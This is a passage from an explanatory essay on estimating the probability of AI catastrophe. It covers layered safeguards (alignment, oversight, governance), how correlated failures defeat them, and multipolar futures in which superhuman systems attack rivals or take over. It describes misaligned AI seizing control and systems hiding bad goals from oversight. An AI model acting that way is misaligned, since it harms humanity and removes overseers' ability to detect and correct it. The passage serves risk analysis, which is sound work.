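Dung's main example is a "multipolar" future with many superhuman AI systems. Some or all of them might have goals that conflict with ours, and people might have no control over them. But if one tried to take over, the others might stop it. Dung suggests that something similar may explain why no human has caused an existential catastrophe so far. No individual is powerful enough, and large groups that might want to would find it hard to coordinate.

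Cappelen and colleagues mentioned this possibility in the original paper and classed it as a limiting case of oversight. Dung thinks it fits badly there, because they define oversight as people detecting and disabling dangerous systems. If a forecaster didn't have such futures in mind when choosing a number for oversight, that number is too low, however broadly the paper defines oversight.

For the same reason, Dung doesn't think it helps to add a fifth category, "other survival stories", which the authors had suggested as a possible refinement. Nobody can put a sensible probability on a category defined as everything they haven't thought of. But if there were a 20% chance of surviving in some other way after all four layers had failed, every total in the table of profiles would fall by a fifth. The moderate optimist's total would fall from 6.25% to 5%, and the pessimist's from 65.61% to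 about 52%.

Dung proposes using survival stories to get an upper bound and "destruction stories", such as Carlsmith's argument, to get a lower one. The lower bound can combine several destruction stories if each probability is conditional on the earlier stories not happening. For example, suppose misaligned AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and deliberate misuse has a 3% chance of causing one if misaligned AI doesn't do so first. The combined chance is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0785, or about 8%.

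If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. For example, Carlsmith's 5% and the strong optimist's 0.01% can't both be right if they use the same definition of catastrophe.

The check works only when the same forecaster makes both estimates, using one definition and one period. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, far above the alignment fan's 21.6%, but that shows only that the two forecasters disagree. Different deadlines are a smaller problem, because any catastrophe before 2070 also falls within the next few thousand years. A lower bound for the short period is therefore also a lower bound for the long one.

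### The authors' reply

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree "in principle" that their model gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and estimate the chance of each. Your estimate of attendance is an upper bound because the friend might stay away for a reason you didn't list, but in practice it is still fairly reliable because you know why people miss parties.

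The comparison assumes that we understand the ways of surviving superintelligent AI about as well as we understand the reasons for missing a party, even though we have experience only with missing parties.

The authors are willing to add multipolar futures as a fifth survival story. But in the version they discuss, aligned AI systems hold back misaligned ones, an idea they connect to research on using weaker AI systems to control stronger ones. Dung's version doesn't need any of the systems to be aligned, so their reply doesn't fully answer it.

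They do offer a simple reason to think that several superintelligences might be safer than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a similar argument, with numbers, in a draft on whether to expect one superintelligence or many. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If a single system wins control of the world, humanity has a 10% chance of a good result. In a large population of systems, about 10% will be aligned. In the reply's version, the systems bargain instead of fighting, and humanity gets a share of the world's resources roughly equal to the aligned systems' share of the population. Most people would prefer a guaranteed tenth of the resources to a 10% chance of getting them all.

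Cappelen and colleagues list several ways this could go wrong. The systems might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, or the aligned ones might be less capable and so have less bargaining power. They conclude that it is hard to say which kind of future is safer.

A multipolar future also has to come about in the first place. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the leading system tries to disable its rival before the rival can defend itself. It succeeds if:

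attack time < lag time + defense time

Attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack, lag time is how far behind the rival started, and defense time is how long the rival needs to prepare. For example, someone might expect a lag of months but attack and defense times of only days. The example probabilities for this case give at least a 92% chance that one system ends up alone, which leaves at most 8% for a multipolar future. If those numbers applied after the other four layers had failed, adding the multipolar story would lower the moderate optimist's total from 6.25% to no less than 5.75%. A rival only days behind would have a much better chance of surviving, so the fifth story would matter more.

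### When one working layer isn't enough

The product is an upper bound only if each layer would be enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues ensure this through their definitions, counting a future as an alignment story only if humanity survives. A forecaster who takes alignment to mean only obedience to an owner could easily overestimate its chance of success.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against combining misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, failures within organizations and competitive pressure to deploy systems into one universal risk equation, because they don't necessarily have the same causes or call for the same safeguards. For example, a good detector of misaligned goals may do nothing to stop a terrorist with an obedient system.

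*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a tree in which one protection isn't enough. It begins with the chance that transformative AI arrives (p₁) and the chance that AI then takes over (p₂). After a takeover, humanity avoids doom only if the AI is both aligned and corrigible, which means that it lets people correct it. If p₃ is the chance that it isn't aligned and p₄ the chance that an aligned one isn't corrigible, then:

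p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If p₃ and p₄ are both 50%, three quarters of takeovers end in doom. In the survival-story model, if alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of succeeding, extremely powerful AI destroys humanity only a quarter of the time. The results differ partly because the economic model applies its two conditions after AI has taken over, when people may no longer be able to stop it.

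## How far can dependence between failures move the answer?

A forecaster who judges each layer separately gets marginal probabilities, but the chain rule requires conditional ones. Marginal probabilities only limit the chance that every layer fails; they don't determine it. In the invented example, alignment fails with probability 0.4, oversight with 0.3 and governance with 0.5. Multiplying these as if the failures were independent gives 6%, but the chance that all three fail could be anything from 0 to 30%.

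### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. In 1935 he proved that they are the best possible limits for someone who knows nothing about the dependence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give them for any number of events, n:

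- The chance that all the events happen is at most the smallest marginal probability.
- It is at least the sum of the marginal probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

The chance that all three layers fail can be at most 30%, by the upper limit given earlier for conjunctive models. It reaches 30% if alignment and governance fail every time oversight fails.

The lower limit is easier to see from the chances of success. Suppose each of three layers works 20% of the time. The chance that at least one works can't be more than 20 + 20 + 20 = 60%, so all three fail together at least 40% of the time. In the running example, the chances of success are 60%, 70% and 50%. These add up to 180%, so at least one layer could always work, and the lower limit is zero.

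The chance that at least one event happens has similar limits. It is at least the largest marginal probability and at most the sum of them all, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. For the three layers, the chance of at least one failure is between 50% and 100%, compared with 79% if the failures are independent.

For more complicated structures, a forecaster can treat the probabilities of the eight paths in the tree as unknowns. They can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and they must match the marginal probability for each layer. A computer can then search for the smallest and largest risks that meet these conditions. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) uses this kind of search when an analyst can't defend any dependence model. In the earlier mixed case, a misaligned system causes a catastrophe unless oversight and governance both work. The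 risk is 26% if the layers are assumed to fail independently, but could be anywhere from 0 to 40% without that assumption.

Ranges this wide aren't much use for a decision, but they narrow even if an analyst knows only that the dependence is positive, meaning that the failures happen together at least as often as they would if they were independent. In this case, which Ferson and colleagues describe, the product of the marginal probabilities is the lower limit, and the chance that all three layers fail is between 6% and 30%. A forecaster who believes that the failures share causes but still multiplies the marginal probabilities has therefore chosen the most optimistic number in the range.

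None of this applies to the probabilities that Carlsmith and Cappelen and colleagues multiply, because those are already conditional.

### The correlation between two failures

To get a single number between the limits, the forecaster has to estimate how strong the dependence is. A common measure for two events is the correlation coefficient φ (phi), which is zero when the events are independent.

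To derive the formula, give each event a score of 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If A has probability p and B has probability q, these are also their average scores. The two scores multiplied together equal 1 only when both events happen, so the average of that product is P(A and B). Subtracting the product of the averages gives the covariance:

covariance = P(A and B) − pq

The variance of a score is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the variance of A's score is p − p², or p(1 − p), and the variance of B's is q(1 − q). A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together:

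φ = [P(A and B) − pq] / √(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Rearranging gives the joint probability:

P(A and B) = pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term is the naive product and the second is the correction for dependence. For alignment and oversight, the naive product is 0.12 and the square root is about 0.2245. If φ is 0.33, the correction is about 0.075, which raises the chance that both fail from 12% to about 19.5%.

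| φ | Both fail | At least one fails | Oversight fails, given that alignment has |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.53 (lowest possible) | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 0 (independent) | 12% | 58% | 30% |
| 0.33 | 19.5% | 50.5% | 49% |
| 0.53 | 24% | 46% | 60% |
| 0.80 (highest possible) | 30% | 40% | 75% |

The row for 0.53 matches the earlier example of a system that hides its bad goals.

A φ of 1 is impossible here. It would mean that the two scores were always the same, so alignment and oversight would have to fail equally often. Alignment fails 40% of the time and oversight only 30%, so even if every failure of oversight comes with a failure of alignment, alignment fails alone in the other 10% of cases. Putting φ = 1 into the formula anyway gives a joint probability of 34%, which is more than oversight's whole chance of failing. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026)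 derives the highest and lowest possible φ from the Fréchet bounds. The highest is:

[min(p, q) − pq] / √(p(1−p)q(1−q))

For alignment and oversight, this is 0.18 / 0.2245, or about 0.80.

The maximum possible correlation (φ) between two failures is lower when their marginal probabilities are further apart. If one layer fails half the time and another fails 1% of the time, φ can't be higher than about 0.10. At that value the rarer failure happens only when the more common one does, so the two are as dependent as they can be, and a correlation of 0.10 doesn't mean they are nearly independent.

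"Correlation" can also refer to other measures. Ferson and colleagues take two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22 and a correlation of 0.2. The formula above gives a joint probability of 0.101. Another model, which allows any correlation from −1 to 1, gives 0.0695, not much higher than the 0.0638 for independent events. Asking for the conditional probability directly is usually safer, because the question "how likely is oversight to fail if alignment has failed?" has only one meaning.

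### Why pairs don't determine all three

With three layers, a forecaster could estimate φ for each pair. That still wouldn't determine the chance that all three fail.

Suppose every pair of failures is independent. Alignment and oversight then fail together 12% of the time, alignment and governance 20%, and oversight and governance 15%. But the chance that all three fail could be anywhere from 0 to 12%. It is 0 if governance always works when the other two have failed, and 12% if it never does. Both extremes are consistent with the same pairwise probabilities, as in the earlier example of the two coins.

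Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, derive the highest possible chance of at least one failure when every pair of failures is independent. It equals the sum of the marginal probabilities minus the product of the largest one and the sum of the others. For the three layers, that is 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, compared with 0.79 under full independence. They also prove that pairwise independence lowers the highest possible chance by at most a quarter from its value when only the marginal probabilities are known.

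If φ is 1/3 for every pair, the chance that all three layers fail is between about 12% and 19.5%, or two to three times the naive product. This range is much narrower than 0 to 30%, so it is still worth estimating φ for each pair.

The range can be far wider with more events. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, consider a bank with 100 borrowers, each with a 1.7% chance of defaulting within a year and a correlation of 1/2 with every other borrower. Depending on how groups of three or more borrowers default together, the bank could need to prepare for anywhere from 1 to 93 defaults to be 99% sure of not seeing more. A standard credit risk model gives a single answer, 57, only because it adds assumptions about how these groups default.

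### Which way dependence moves the risk

For two events, the chance that at least one happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). If positive dependence adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance that both fail, it takes 7.5 points off the chance that at least one does. Shared causes therefore raise the risk if a catastrophe happens only when every layer fails, and lower it if one failure is enough.

Dependence doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2 across the three layers. If failures tend to come together, it is more likely that all three layers fail, and also more likely that none do, than if they were independent.

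| Dependence between the three layers | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 79% |
| φ = 1/3 for every pair | 12–19.5% | 62–69% |
| Strongest positive dependence | 30% | 50% |

In the last row, the failures are nested. Nothing fails in 50% of futures, only governance fails in 10%, governance and alignment fail in another 10%, and all three fail in 30%. *Correlation breakdown, copula credit default models and arbitrage* (2009) describes the same "ladder" for company defaults and finds that it is the only pattern in which every pair has its highest possible correlation.

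In Fontana and colleagues' results for the standard credit model, a higher correlation between borrowers makes terrible years worse but moderately bad years rarer. As the correlation rises from 1/6 to 5/6, the number of defaults that the bank can be 99% sure of not exceeding rises from 29 to 94, while the number it can be 90% sure of not exceeding falls from 5 to zero.

Positive dependence also narrows the disagreement about structure. A forecaster who thinks all three layers must fail starts at 6%, and one who thinks a single failure is enough starts at 79%. If both learn that the failures share causes, the first should raise their estimate and the second should lower theirs, but the estimates can't get closer than 30% and 50%.

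The rule has exceptions when there are three or more events. If every pair is independent but governance always fails when alignment and oversight both fail, the chance that all three fail rises from 6% to 12%, and the chance that at least one fails rises from 79% to 85%. By contrast, a common cause that makes every layer more likely to fail raises the chance that all three fail and lowers the chance that at least one does.

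In a mixed structure, the result depends on which failures are related. In the earlier example, a misaligned system causes a catastrophe unless oversight and governance both work. If oversight and governance failures have a φ of 1/3 and alignment is independent of both, the risk falls from 26% to 23%, because the two protections tend to fail together, so it is less common for at least one to fail. If oversight and governance tend to fail when alignment has failed, the risk rises and could reach 40%.

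The model in *AI doom is not only disjunctive* includes dependence between projects and between the layers inside each project. With ten independent projects at 6% each, the total risk is 46%. If all ten would fail in exactly the same futures, it is only 6%. If the projects also share a flaw that makes the layers inside each one fail together, the risk per project rises to 19.5%, and the total is also 19.5% if the projects still all fail in the same futures. That total is less than half of the 46% that a forecaster would get by assuming independence throughout, even though each project is more than three times as dangerous.

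### When one failure makes another less likely

Negative dependence has the opposite effects. It lowers the chance that all the layers fail and raises the chance that at least one does.

One failure could make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues say that people counting on an AI ban should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for it. An accident is often a failure of oversight, so if this strategy works, governance is more likely to succeed after oversight has failed. Suppose governance fails half the time overall, but only a quarter of the time when alignment and oversight have both failed. The chance that all three fail is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 3%, half the naive product of 6%. The strategy can work only if the accident is visible and leaves people time to respond, so it can't help when an oversight failure leads straight to catastrophe.

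Ferson and colleagues give the example of a plant with two safety systems, one of which always switches on first and so gets most of the wear. The two are then less likely to fail together than independent systems would be.

Negative dependence between failures is more limited than positive dependence. If a failure of alignment makes the other two failures less likely, those two will tend to happen together, which is positive dependence. When every pair in a group of n events has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). The limit is −0.5 for three events and about −0.01 for the 100 borrowers, whose correlation can be as high as 1.

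Rare events can have only a slight negative correlation, even when there are just two of them. For two events with the same probability p, up to one half, *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) gives the lowest possible correlation as −p/(1 − p). If two layers each fail 1% of the time, that is about −0.01. Multiplying their failure rates gives a 0.01% chance that both fail. Negative dependence could reduce that chance to zero, and positive dependence could raise it to 1%, a hundred times as high. So when layers are reliable, wrongly assuming independence can make a forecast much too optimistic but, in percentage points, only slightly too pessimistic.

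### Rarer failures and more layers

Making each layer more reliable lowers the risk but also makes the naive product less trustworthy. The table shows two layers with the same marginal probability of failure and a φ of 0.1.

| Chance that each layer fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if φ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 27.5% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.109% | 11 |
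| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 |

When the two probabilities are equal, the chance that the second layer fails given that the first has failed is p + φ(1 − p). As p shrinks, this approaches φ, so it never falls below 10% in the table. Even if engineers made both layers a thousand times more reliable in ordinary conditions, the backup would still fail at least one time in ten when needed if φ stayed at 0.1.

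When failures are rare, dependence matters much less if any one of them is enough to cause the disaster than if they must all happen together. Ferson and colleagues use two events with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%. The chance of at least one is between 0.2% and 0.3% whatever the dependence, so the answer assuming independence, just under 0.3%, can't be far wrong. The chance of both is between zero and 0.1%, and the upper limit is 500 times the 0.0002% found by assuming independence.

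Adding layers also makes independence a more dangerous assumption. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten techniques in a ten-layer stack fail is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together, ten times the single technique's failure rate.

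Even partial dependence can make the naive product far too low. Suppose each of ten techniques fails 10% of the time overall, but each one after the first fails half the time when all the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all ten fail is then 0.1 × 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 5,000. That is still much lower than the chance that a single technique fails, but it is about two million times the naive product of 0.1¹⁰. The error grows fivefold with each technique after the first, because the naive product uses 0.1 where the correct number is 0.5.

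A common cause also sets a minimum on the chance of total failure, however many layers there are. If there is a 2% chance of a condition that would defeat every layer, the chance of total failure is at least 2%. Ferson and colleagues note that common causes often matter more in engineering than random failures of individual parts. There is some evidence of shared failures in AI too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test of programs written by different AI models, in which taking a majority vote of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

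All of this affects optimists more than pessimists. Cappelen and colleagues' five imaginary forecasters gave conditional probabilities, but suppose someone reached the same numbers by judging each of the four layers separately. The chance of destruction could then be anywhere in these ranges:

| Forecaster | Naive product | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 0–10% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 0–50% |
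| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 0–50% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 47.88% | 35–70% |
| Pessimist | 65.61% | 60–90% |

For the pessimist, catastrophe is probable whatever the dependence. The strong optimist's risk could be a thousand times higher than the naive product, so anyone who relies on a number as low as 0.01% needs good evidence that the layers don't fail together.

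## How can a forecaster correct for shared causes and shared evidence?

The marginal probabilities of failure for alignment, oversight and governance are consistent with anything from a 0 to 30% chance that all three fail. To get a single number, a forecaster has to add information about how the failures are related. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom). Forecasters therefore have to choose their own corrections. AI forecasters already use some of these corrections, and others come from nuclear engineering and finance.

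### Two problems that look alike

Two coins from the same mint might share an unknown bias. If the first lands heads, we have a reason to expect heads from the second, but only because we have learned something about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second coin from the first toss. But if the coins are glued together, both heads up, they will always land the same way, whether or not we know the bias.

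Safeguards can share a cause of failure or share evidence about their reliability. Two monitoring systems on one computer share a cause of failure, because a power cut disables both. Two systems on separate computers might share only evidence, for example if both reliability estimates come from one experiment. If that experiment was misleading, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes shared causes from shared evidence in its 2017 guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments. It calls the second the "state-of-knowledge correlation". The pumps in one cooling system might fail together from a common cause. Every pump of that type in the plant, including those in unrelated systems, might also share a failure rate that engineers estimated from the same data. The NRC warns that correcting for one doesn't correct for the other, so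 a model should include both.

A forecaster can distinguish shared causes from shared evidence by asking whether the failures would still be related if we knew every failure rate exactly. If so, they have a common cause. The distinction is less clear for an event that can happen only once. For example, the difficulty of alignment could make several safeguards fail, but we are also unsure how difficult alignment is. The same arithmetic often works for both shared causes and shared evidence, but the remedies differ. Better evidence can fix a shared error in the estimates, but it won't stop a power cut from disabling two monitors.

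### Asking for conditional probabilities in order

The most direct correction is to estimate the conditional probabilities that the chain rule uses, as Carlsmith, Cappelen and colleagues, and *The Economics of p(doom)* all do. The forecaster puts the layers in order and, before each estimate, imagines a world in which all the earlier layers have failed. "How likely is oversight to fail?" becomes "If some AI systems have goals that would lead them to cause a catastrophe, how likely is it that people won't detect them or won't be able to stop them?"

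This method needs no model of why the failures are related. A forecaster can check the answers against the marginal probabilities. If alignment has a 40% chance of failing and oversight has a 30% chance, oversight can fail at most 75% of the time when alignment has failed. The forecaster can also start again with the layers in a different order. The individual numbers will change, but their product should stay the same.

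The probability that oversight fails once alignment has failed is hard to estimate, because nobody has seen a world where alignment has failed and because it could fail in many different ways. If systems learned to hide their goals, oversight is likely to fail too, but if one developer skipped its safety tests, oversight by everyone else might still work well. The right conditional probability is an average over all these cases, weighted by how likely each one is once alignment has failed, so a forecaster who pictures only one of them could be far off.

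### Adding a hidden state

Instead of doing that averaging in their head, a forecaster can write the cases down. A hidden state is a condition that affects several layers but that we can't yet observe. The procedure is:

1. Describe two or more possible states of the world and give each a probability.
2. Estimate how often each layer fails in each state.
3. Multiply the failure rates within each state.
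4. Average the results, weighted by the probabilities of the states.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the hard one, AI systems are good at hiding their goals and developers are racing each other. In the easy one, systems are simple to inspect and developers are willing to wait.

| | Hard world | Easy world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Oversight fails | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
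| Governance fails | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All three fail | 0.308 | 0.001 | 0.1545 |

The marginal probabilities are still 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, but the chance that all three layers fail is 15.45% instead of 6%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the hard world.

These failures are independent within each world. They are related overall because each one is evidence about which world we are in. The hard world starts at 50%. If alignment fails, its probability rises to 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.4 = 87.5%, and the chance that oversight fails becomes 0.875 × 0.55 + 0.125 × 0.05 = 0.4875. If oversight fails as well, the hard world is almost 99% likely, and governance fails with probability 0.792. The chain rule then gives the same answer as the table:

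0.4 × 0.4875 × 0.792 = 0.1545

Starting with governance and working backward gives 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.687, which is also 0.1545.

With three layers and two states, the method needs seven numbers, the same as a full tree. With ten layers and two states, it needs 21, compared with 1,023 for a full tree.

The result depends heavily on how much the two worlds differ. In each row below, the worlds are equally likely and the marginal probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5.

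| Failure rates in the hard world | Failure rates in the easy world | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 7.2% |
| 0.7, 0.55, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 | 15.45% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 24% |

A forecaster can't choose between these rows from the marginal probabilities. They need a view about how badly things go in the hard world, which is close to their original question but more concrete. The other weakness is the assumption that failures are independent within each state. If the layers in the hard world share some further cause, 0.308 is too low.

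Some AI forecasters have suggested this kind of correction. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Nanda asked for warning shots to be a separate variable. It would have worked much like a hidden state, because a world with clear warnings is safer at several steps. Larger probability models can include many such variables at once.

### The beta factor

Sometimes a forecaster believes that the layers' failures share causes but can't list those causes. Engineers have the same problem with machinery. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish explicit models, which name each shared cause, from implicit ones, which use a single number for all the causes not named. For two pressure sensors, an explicit model might include a blockage in the pipe that feeds both and a technician who miscalibrates both.

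The most common implicit model is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Suppose each layer fails with probability Q. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of those failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every layer at once. All n layers can then fail because the shared cause strikes, which has probability βQ, or because each of them fails for its own reasons:

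P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The earlier stack of ten safety techniques, each failing 10% of the time, had a one in 10 billion chance of total failure if the failures were independent. If β is 0.1, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and the second is 0.09¹⁰, which is too small to matter. The chance of total failure is therefore about 1%, which is 100 million times the estimate that assumes independence, even though 90% of each technique's failures are still independent of the others.

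Engineers set β by expert judgment, from records of past failures or with a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist, proposed by Humphreys in 1987, that scores a system on eight subjects, including how well its parts are separated, how similar they are and how good the operating procedures are. The worst possible scores give a β of about 30% and the best about 0.1%. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a longer checklist with 37 questions. It gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors and shutdown devices such as valves, and from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units between them. Critics complain that many of the questions in the IEC checklist are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores.

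An AI forecaster shouldn't simply borrow these values, which describe hardware with a long operating history. The formula also fits our three layers poorly, because engineers designed it for identical components. When failure rates differ, engineers replace Q with the geometric mean, which is about 0.39 for rates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The model then gives about 8% for a β of 0.1, and a β of about 0.35 matches the hidden-state result of 15.45%. A β of 1 gives 39%, which is impossible because all three layers can't fail together more often than oversight fails, which is 30% of the time. Rausand and Lundteigen advise using the geometric mean only when the failure rates are of similar size. Ours are, so the problem here is that the rates are high as well as unequal.

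The model can also be too pessimistic, because a shared cause often disables some components and spares others. Per Hokstad's multiple beta-factor model allows for this by multiplying βQ by a correction that shrinks as components are added. The correction is 1 for two components, 0.5 for three and 0.15 for six. For six layers with Q and β both at 0.1, the chance of total failure falls from about 1% to about 0.15%. The corrections are based on expert judgment. The 0.5, for instance, is an estimate of how often a third component fails when two have already failed, so the forecaster still has to estimate conditional probabilities.

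Another alternative, the binomial failure rate model, assumes that shocks hit the whole system at random and that each component has some chance of failing in each shock. If that chance is 20%, a shock disables all three components in a group only 0.8% of the time. To estimate how often shocks occur, engineers also have to count the ones that broke nothing, and they often have no record of those.

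### How many independent layers is a stack worth?

One way to express the correction is the effective number of independent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the same failure rate as the real ones, that would give the same chance of total failure:

effective number = log P(all fail) / log Q

Each of the ten techniques has a 0.1 chance of failing, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.01. Since log 0.01 / log 0.1 = 2, the ten related layers protect no better than two independent ones. The gap between ten and two is a correlation discount, the reduction in credit for extra layers that tend to fail when the others do.

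| Layers (Q = 0.1) | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 1.97 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 2.00 |

The third layer still helps a little, but further layers add almost nothing. Adding layers can't raise the effective number much above 1 + log β / log Q. That limit is 2 for the values in the table, but only 1.5 if each layer fails 1% of the time and β stays at 0.1. These layers are more reliable, but each fails so rarely that the shared cause accounts for almost all of the remaining risk.

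A different model of dependence gives a different count. In the earlier example, each technique after the first fails half the time once all the previous ones have failed, so ten techniques are worth about 3.7 independent ones. If we use the geometric mean again, the three layers in the hidden-state example are worth about two.

Suppose a developer with the ten-layer stack can add one more technique. An eleventh layer that fails 10% of the time and shares the common cause leaves the risk at about 1%. A technique that fails half the time but doesn't share the cause cuts the risk to 0.5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues that research should often favor techniques whose failures are less correlated with the rest, even if they fail more often.

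### Copulas

A copula is a mathematical rule that combines marginal probabilities into a joint probability while leaving the marginals unchanged. Banks widely used the best-known one, the Gaussian copula, before the 2008 financial crisis to price bundles of loans, where the danger was that many borrowers would default together.

To apply it here, give each layer an invisible score from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The layer fails if its score is below a cutoff, which the forecaster sets to match the marginal probability. The cutoffs are about −0.25 for alignment, −0.52 for oversight and 0 for governance. To make the failures dependent, each score combines a factor that all the layers share, M, with a part of its own, Z:

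score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M and Z are independent draws from the same bell curve, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two scores. All three layers fail together 6% of the time if ρ is 0, about 15.6% if it is 0.5, and 30%, the highest possible value, if it is 1. The 15.6% figure is very close to the hidden-state result. M is also a kind of hidden state, with a continuous range of difficulty instead of two worlds.

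This method needs only one number beyond the marginal probabilities, the correlation ρ between the invisible scores. It is easy to misread ρ as the correlation between the failures themselves, φ. A ρ of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of about 1/3 for each pair of layers.

The Gaussian copula has a more serious weakness in the tails, meaning the rare, extreme outcomes. It makes common failures strongly dependent, but the dependence fades as failures become rarer. The table shows how often a second layer fails when the first has failed.

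| Chance that each layer fails | Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5 | Beta factor, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 51% |
| 10% | 32% | 18% |
| 1% | 13% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

The chance keeps falling toward zero in the Gaussian column, so very reliable layers end up nearly independent, but it never drops below 10% in the beta column. Another common choice, the Student's t copula, can keep much more dependence in the tails. With the same ρ and four degrees of freedom (a setting that controls how often extreme values occur), the chance levels off at about 25%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every marginal probability and on ρ, yet give estimates of a rare joint failure that differ several-fold because they chose different copulas. Data from ordinary conditions can do little to show which copula is right.

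This hardly matters for layers that fail 30% to 50% of the time, but it matters a great deal if someone claims that every safeguard is 99.9% reliable. Neither Carlsmith nor Cappelen and colleagues used copulas or the beta factor, so anyone who applies these tools to their kind of forecast is still borrowing them from other fields.

### When the estimates share evidence

Cappelen and colleagues' strong optimist gives each of four layers a 10% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, and their pessimist gives each a 90% chance. Suppose a forecaster can't tell which is right and weights the two views equally. The average chance of failure per layer is then 50%, and multiplying that average across the four layers gives 6.25%.

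The correct calculation averages the two forecasters' totals instead. The chance of destruction is 0.01% if the optimist is right and 65.61% if the pessimist is right. The average is 32.8%, more than five times the earlier figure.

| Layers | Average the failure rates, then multiply | Multiply, then average the totals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 2.9 |
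| 4 | 6.25% | 32.8% | 5.2 |

The reason is an inequality. If X is an uncertain failure rate that applies to two or more layers, and E means the average, then:

E(Xⁿ) > [E(X)]ⁿ

With two layers, E(X²) exceeds (E(X))² by exactly the variance of X. Here the average of X is 0.5 and its variance is 0.16, so E(X²) = 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. High failure rates raise the average of the products more than low ones reduce it, because a product can't go below zero.

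The NRC gives the same explanation in a 2013 draft of its guidance, using the example of two parallel valves that must both fail for the system to fail. Engineers estimate the failure rate of both valves from the same data. The average estimate is 0.0015, with a standard deviation of about 0.0019. Squaring the average gives a system failure probability of about 2.3 in a million, but the correct average is 6 in a million, or 2.7 times as high. The NRC adds that the error is larger when the uncertainty is wide or when more than two events share the same evidence. AI forecasts usually have both features.

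A small doubt can account for most of the risk in a forecast. Someone who is 90% sure that the strong optimist is right, and gives the pessimist the other 10%, has an average failure rate of 18% per layer. Multiplying that rate across four layers gives about a 0.1% chance that all four fail, but the correct answer is 6.6%, almost all of it from the 10% chance that the pessimist is right.

Engineers usually correct for shared evidence by simulation. A computer draws a value for every uncertain failure rate, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells analysts to group the estimates that rest on the same data and use a single draw for the whole group in each run. If two valves' failure rates are estimated from the same data, a run that draws a high rate for one uses the same rate for the other. The NRC prefers that analysts do this from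 the start, because finding out whether it matters can take as much work as doing it.

Analysts often discard combinations of failures whose calculated probability is below some threshold. If they do this before allowing for shared evidence, they may discard combinations whose corrected probability would be above it. Someone forecasting AI outcomes could make the same mistake by ignoring a scenario because multiplying its separate probabilities gives a result that looks negligible.

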